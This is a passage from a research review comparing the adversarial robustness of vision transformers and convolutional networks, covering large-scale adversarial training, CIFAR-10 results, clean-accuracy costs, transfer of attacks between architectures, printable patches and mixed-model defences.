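Reznik and colleagues also tested the four ARES models with no limit on the size of a change. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the models would confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. People agreed with the majority of other participants about 86% of the time. Both families, though robust at 4/255, therefore still made gross errors on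 pictures that most people label consistently.

### Adversarial training at very large scale

The highest reported ImageNet result comes from a plain vision transformer that is not on the RobustBench list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a billion web images. The model reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also beat the previous best by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1, although it had not been trained on those norms.

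Adversarial training at this scale would normally require too much computation, so Wang and colleagues split it into two stages. The longer first stage used single-step attacks and images of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the usual area. The short second stage used three-step attacks and full-size images. In a trial with ViT-B on ImageNet, shrinking the images cut the first stage's computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%.

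Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on web images, which come with captions instead of class labels. A separate network, which they kept fixed, turned each caption into a vector, and the classifier learned to match attacked images to the right captions.

This record is strong evidence that transformers can use very large amounts of data in adversarial training, but weak evidence that they use it better than convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues concentrated on ViTs, and their largest model had about five times the parameters of earlier robust models and was trained on about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains. A comparison with a ConvNeXt trained at the same scale is missing.

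### Small images

Convolutional networks led on CIFAR-10 for years. The most robust model on the RobustBench list is a convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The best transformer on the list, an XCiT-L12, ranks 43rd with 57.58%.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reversed the earlier ranking, putting ViTs ahead of WideResNets. They trained ViTs with patches of only 2 by 2 pixels and added 50 million synthetic images from an image generator, which earlier researchers had already used to train WideResNets. They trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a constant β sets the weight given to robustness relative to clean accuracy. The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results and the three strongest WideResNets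 they discuss, one of which has a modified design.

| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16, modified | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Over 302 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
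| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The headline figure of 74.97% is 3.9 points above the modified WideResNet-70-16, the best WideResNet in the main comparison, but most of that gap comes from training for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. At 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 leads the modified network by 1.1 points and ViT-B/2 by 0.2. At 10,000 epochs, the lead over WideResNet-94-16 is 1.3 points, although that network trained on six times as many synthetic images.

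The smaller model's lead also depends on tuning. Wu and colleagues found that β = 3 suited the ViT, while earlier work had settled on β = 5 for WideResNets. With β = 5, ViT-B/2 reached about 71.0%, which is 0.3 points above the standard WideResNet-70-16 and slightly below the modified one. That is still a good result for a network with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image.

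Wu and colleagues tested whether the transformers' lead came from the optimiser, Lion. Switching a smaller WideResNet from SGD to Lion raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. ViT-B/2 needed Lion, because with SGD even its clean accuracy was only 75.06%.

ViT-B/2 also needed synthetic images. In runs of 1,000 epochs, its accuracy under PGD was 56.9% when it trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic. WideResNets therefore seem to have dominated on small images for so long largely because data was scarce.

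### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes a classifier worse at labelling unaltered pictures. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.12% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.52 percentage points below ordinary versions of the same or the closest architectures. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the loss averaged 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100.

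The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust models averaged 77.94%, which is 4.56 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data and 13.06 points below the best one.

These losses depend on the baseline. For older networks, Bunzel used the clean accuracy achieved with their original training recipes. The loss for every robust ResNet-50 would be 2.7 points larger if the baseline were the ResNet-50 that Liu, Mao and colleagues trained with a modern recipe.

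Bunzel gives no separate averages for the two families, but Bai and colleagues' matched pair allows a rough comparison. After adversarial training, the GELU ResNet-50 was 9.5 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, and DeiT-S lost 10.3 points. Among the larger models, the transformers are slightly more accurate on clean images. ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 0.4 points in Singh and colleagues' tests, and Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 0.9 points in ARES.

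## Whether attacks made on one family fool the other

A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradients, but can download or train a different classifier (called a substitute or surrogate model), run a white-box attack on it, and send the resulting images to the target. This works only if adversarial examples transfer, meaning that images made to fool the substitute also fool the target. If they rarely transferred between convolutional networks and transformers, an attacker would need to know or guess which family the target belongs to.

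### The transfer rate

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* defines the transfer rate from a source model i to a target model j as

t(i → j) = (number of images with Cⱼ(Aᵢ(x)) ≠ y) / m

Here Aᵢ(x) is the altered image the attack computes from the gradients of the source model i, Cⱼ is the label the target model j gives it, and y is the correct label. The m test images are those that both models classify correctly before the attack. If the target mislabels 118 of 1,000 altered images, the transfer rate is 11.8%. The formula counts every altered image, including any that failed to fool the source, so a weak attack also lowers the rate.

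Mahmood and colleagues measured this rate for every pair of models from their white-box tests, at the same budgets (about 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 16 on ImageNet). For each pair, they used 1,000 images, ran FGSM, PGD and MIM on the source model, and reported the highest of the three rates.

Images made on BiT-M-R50x1, a pre-trained ResNet, fooled ViT-L-16 in 5.7% of cases on CIFAR-10, 15.5% on CIFAR-100 and 11.8% on ImageNet. Images made on ViT-L-16 fooled the BiT model in 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3% of cases. (The ImageNet figures are for a version of ViT-L-16 that takes 512-pixel images.) With 1,000 images, gaps this large can't be chance. MIM fooled this BiT on every image in the white-box tests, so the low rates against ViT-L-16 aren't due to the attack failing on its source model.

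The table averages the published rates over all pairs of each kind, leaving out a hybrid model.

| Source → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT → another ViT | 73% | 82% | 59% |
| ViT → BiT | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| BiT → ViT | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| ViT → ResNet | 16% | 11% | 37% |
| ResNet → ViT | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8% | 5% | 18% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17% | 29% | 40% |

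Adversarial images transfer much more often between ViTs than between ViTs and either kind of convolutional network, BiT or ResNet. But two networks don't necessarily share the same weaknesses just because both use convolution. On all three datasets, images made on BiTs fooled ResNets less often than images made on ViTs did. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treat ViTs, BiTs and ResNets as three separate groups.

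Attacks don't always transfer well, even between two versions of the same transformer. On ImageNet, images made to fool either ViT-B-16 or ViT-L-16 also fooled the other about 90% of the time when both models used 224-pixel images. Images made on the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the 512-pixel version only 64.5% of the time, and those made on the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel one 43.4% of the time.

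### Which direction works better

In five of the table's six comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks, attack images made on the ViTs fooled the convolutional networks more often than the other way around. The exception is the comparison with ResNets on CIFAR-100, where images made on the ResNets fooled the ViTs almost twice as often as the reverse.

On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues also found that images made on convolutional networks rarely fooled ViTs, while images made on ViTs fooled other models more often. At large budgets, images made on ViTs could be more effective than those made on convolutional networks. They used only FGSM, at budgets up to 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), because earlier researchers had found that single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones.

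Their measure exaggerates the asymmetry somewhat because it includes errors the target makes without any attack, about 21% for ViT-L/16 and 31% for ShuffleNet, a small convolutional network. But FGSM may understate how well attack images made on ViTs transfer. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked BiT-M-R50x1 with CIFAR-10 images made on ViT-L-16, FGSM succeeded on 21.5% and MIM on 42.5%.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested 12 ViT–ResNet pairs at a budget of one grey level and found that attacks barely transferred between the two families. PGD images made on the ViTs lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and images made on the ResNets changed the ViTs' accuracy by between +0.1 and −1.3 points. The same attacks reduced accuracy to between 2% and 25% on the models they were made on.

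These changes are tiny, and most would mean little on their own with 1,000 images. But the attack images made on the ViT did more damage in all 12 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance even though the pairs share test images. With FGSM, they did more damage in 10 of the 12 pairs, the same in one and less in the other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give no rates for transfer between two ResNets or two ViTs, so it isn't clear how much of the failure to transfer is due to the difference in architecture and how much to the very small perturbation budget.

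In all three studies, attacks usually transferred better from ViTs to convolutional networks than in the other direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and Inception v3 for newer attacks.

Shao and colleagues apply their frequency explanation to transfer, arguing that attacks made on ViTs transfer better because ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns, which are specific to each model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also saw that perturbations made on ViTs line up with patch borders, while those made on ResNets have no such structure.

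A simpler explanation is that some target models tolerate any change of a given size better than others, whether it is adversarial or random. Mahmood and colleagues mapped how each model's label for an image changed as they added adversarial and random noise. On the CIFAR-10 image, none of the random noise they tested made a ViT change its label, while the ResNets were very sensitive to perturbation. One image per dataset is weak evidence, but the explanation is easy to test. Subtracting the target's error rate under random noise of the same size from the transfer rate would leave only the part due to shared weaknesses.

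### Different architectures or unsuitable attacks

A low transfer rate can mean that two models have different weaknesses, or that the attack fitted its perturbation too closely to the source model. Mahmood and colleagues' results suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the gap, because the transfer rate depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 images that ViT-L-16 and BiT-M-R50x1 both classify correctly, attacking the ViT with PGD gave a transfer rate of 17.9%, compared with 42.5% for MIM. A study that used only PGD, the better-known white-box attack, would have found much less transfer between the families.

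The substitute's training matters too. In a separate experiment, Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled by the target model, ViT-L-16, and trained different substitutes on them.

| Substitute | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, no pre-training | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 84.4% |
| ViT-B-32, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 53.0% |

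The two ViT substitutes have the same architecture, but one was the best of the three substitutes and the other was the worst. The convolutional substitute beat the ViT that had too little data to learn from. The pre-trained substitute and the target were also pre-trained on the same data, which may have made their weaknesses more alike.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained substitute models produced attack images that transferred better than those from ordinary substitutes, both from convolutional networks to ViTs and from ViTs to convolutional networks. The level of transfer varied with the architecture, but adversarial training of the substitute increased it in every combination.

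The strongest evidence against a fixed barrier between the two families comes from attacks designed to transfer. Many of these compute gradients on altered copies of the image, such as resized or cropped ones, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one model. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these attacks at a budget of 16/255, nearly the same as Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet budget. The next table gives the average success rates of one of them, L2T, against three convolutional networks and three transformers.

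| Substitute | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B | 85.3% | 89.7% |

The best attack Mahmood and colleagues made on ResNet-50 had fooled ViT-B-16 only 23.8% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Li and colleagues used different transformer targets (DeiT-B, Swin-T and ViT-S), and DeiT and Swin were less robust than plain ViTs in Shao and colleagues' white-box tests. Still, a rise from about a quarter to about three quarters is hard to attribute to the targets alone. Another attack in the comparison, MuMoDIG, fooled DeiT-B on 73.39% of images made on ResNet-50, and L2T fooled it on 70.23%.

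In these results, each substitute still works best against its own family. ViT-B's images fool the other family somewhat more often than ResNet-50's do, but this gap is much smaller than in most of the 2021 comparisons. The figures should be treated with some caution because the table they come from lists identical results for two substitutes on five of the six targets under a different attack, almost certainly a copying error.

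Li and colleagues' own method reaches higher success rates, such as 89.47% from ResNet-50 to DeiT-B, but these rates don't measure transfer alone. They train an image generator on adversarial examples made on both a convolutional network and a ViT. During the attack, the generator produces altered images, and the attacker submits them to the target to see which ones work. As they describe it, the method also applies the ℓ∞ limit to a compressed representation of the image, which doesn't by itself keep every pixel within 16/255.

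Knowing that a target is a transformer may help an attacker more than knowing that it is a convolutional network. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% among vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% among convolutional networks.

### Patches designed for printing

Like the Texture Patch Attack, printable patches cover part of the picture and fall outside the usual norms. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (*Vision Transformers*, 2025) adapted a method that other researchers had developed for making printable patches against convolutional person detectors. The method adds creases to the pattern during the search to imitate folds in clothing. They tested it on four ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned to tell whether a picture shows a person.

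The attack made the models miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. Two models differed mainly in their original training data. The one trained on the larger ImageNet-21k missed 40.04%, and the one trained on ordinary ImageNet missed 66.40%.

Cools and colleagues conclude that patches transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs, but they appear to have optimised a new patch against each ViT. So although the technique works on both families, the results don't show that a patch made on a convolutional network would fool a ViT. In their one example of a patch moved between models, both models were ViTs.

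The patches were also tested digitally, without being printed. Each patch covered 30% to 60% of the picture, and none was compared with a random patch of the same size, which might also hide the person. The patches didn't cause all the errors, since one of the four models, DINOv3, had missed about 31% of people in an earlier test with no patch.

### Systems that combine both families

If an image that fools one family usually doesn't fool the other, a system with a model from each might be harder to attack. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a system that chooses at random between a ViT-L-16 and a large BiT for each image. On ImageNet, a white-box attack on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT 26.3% of the time, so it would fool the combined system about 63% of the time.

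That estimate assumes that the attacker ignores the second model. A white-box attacker can instead search for one perturbation that fools both. Such an attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. So even when attacks made on one model alone seldom fool the other, an image within the perturbation budget may still fool both.

The combination helped much more against attackers without gradient access. In the hardest transfer test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data and a substitute model with the same pre-training as the target models. The combined system kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Against RayS, which uses only predicted labels, the gains were 32 to 73 points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to that of the individual models.

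Some of the gain against RayS may come from switching models at random rather than from mixing families. Each step in RayS is based on the target's last output, and random switching makes those outputs inconsistent. Testing a system that switches at random between two ViTs would show how much of the protection comes from the switching. The transfer test also predates attacks such as L2T, which would probably remove much of the advantage of a system that relies on low transfer between families.
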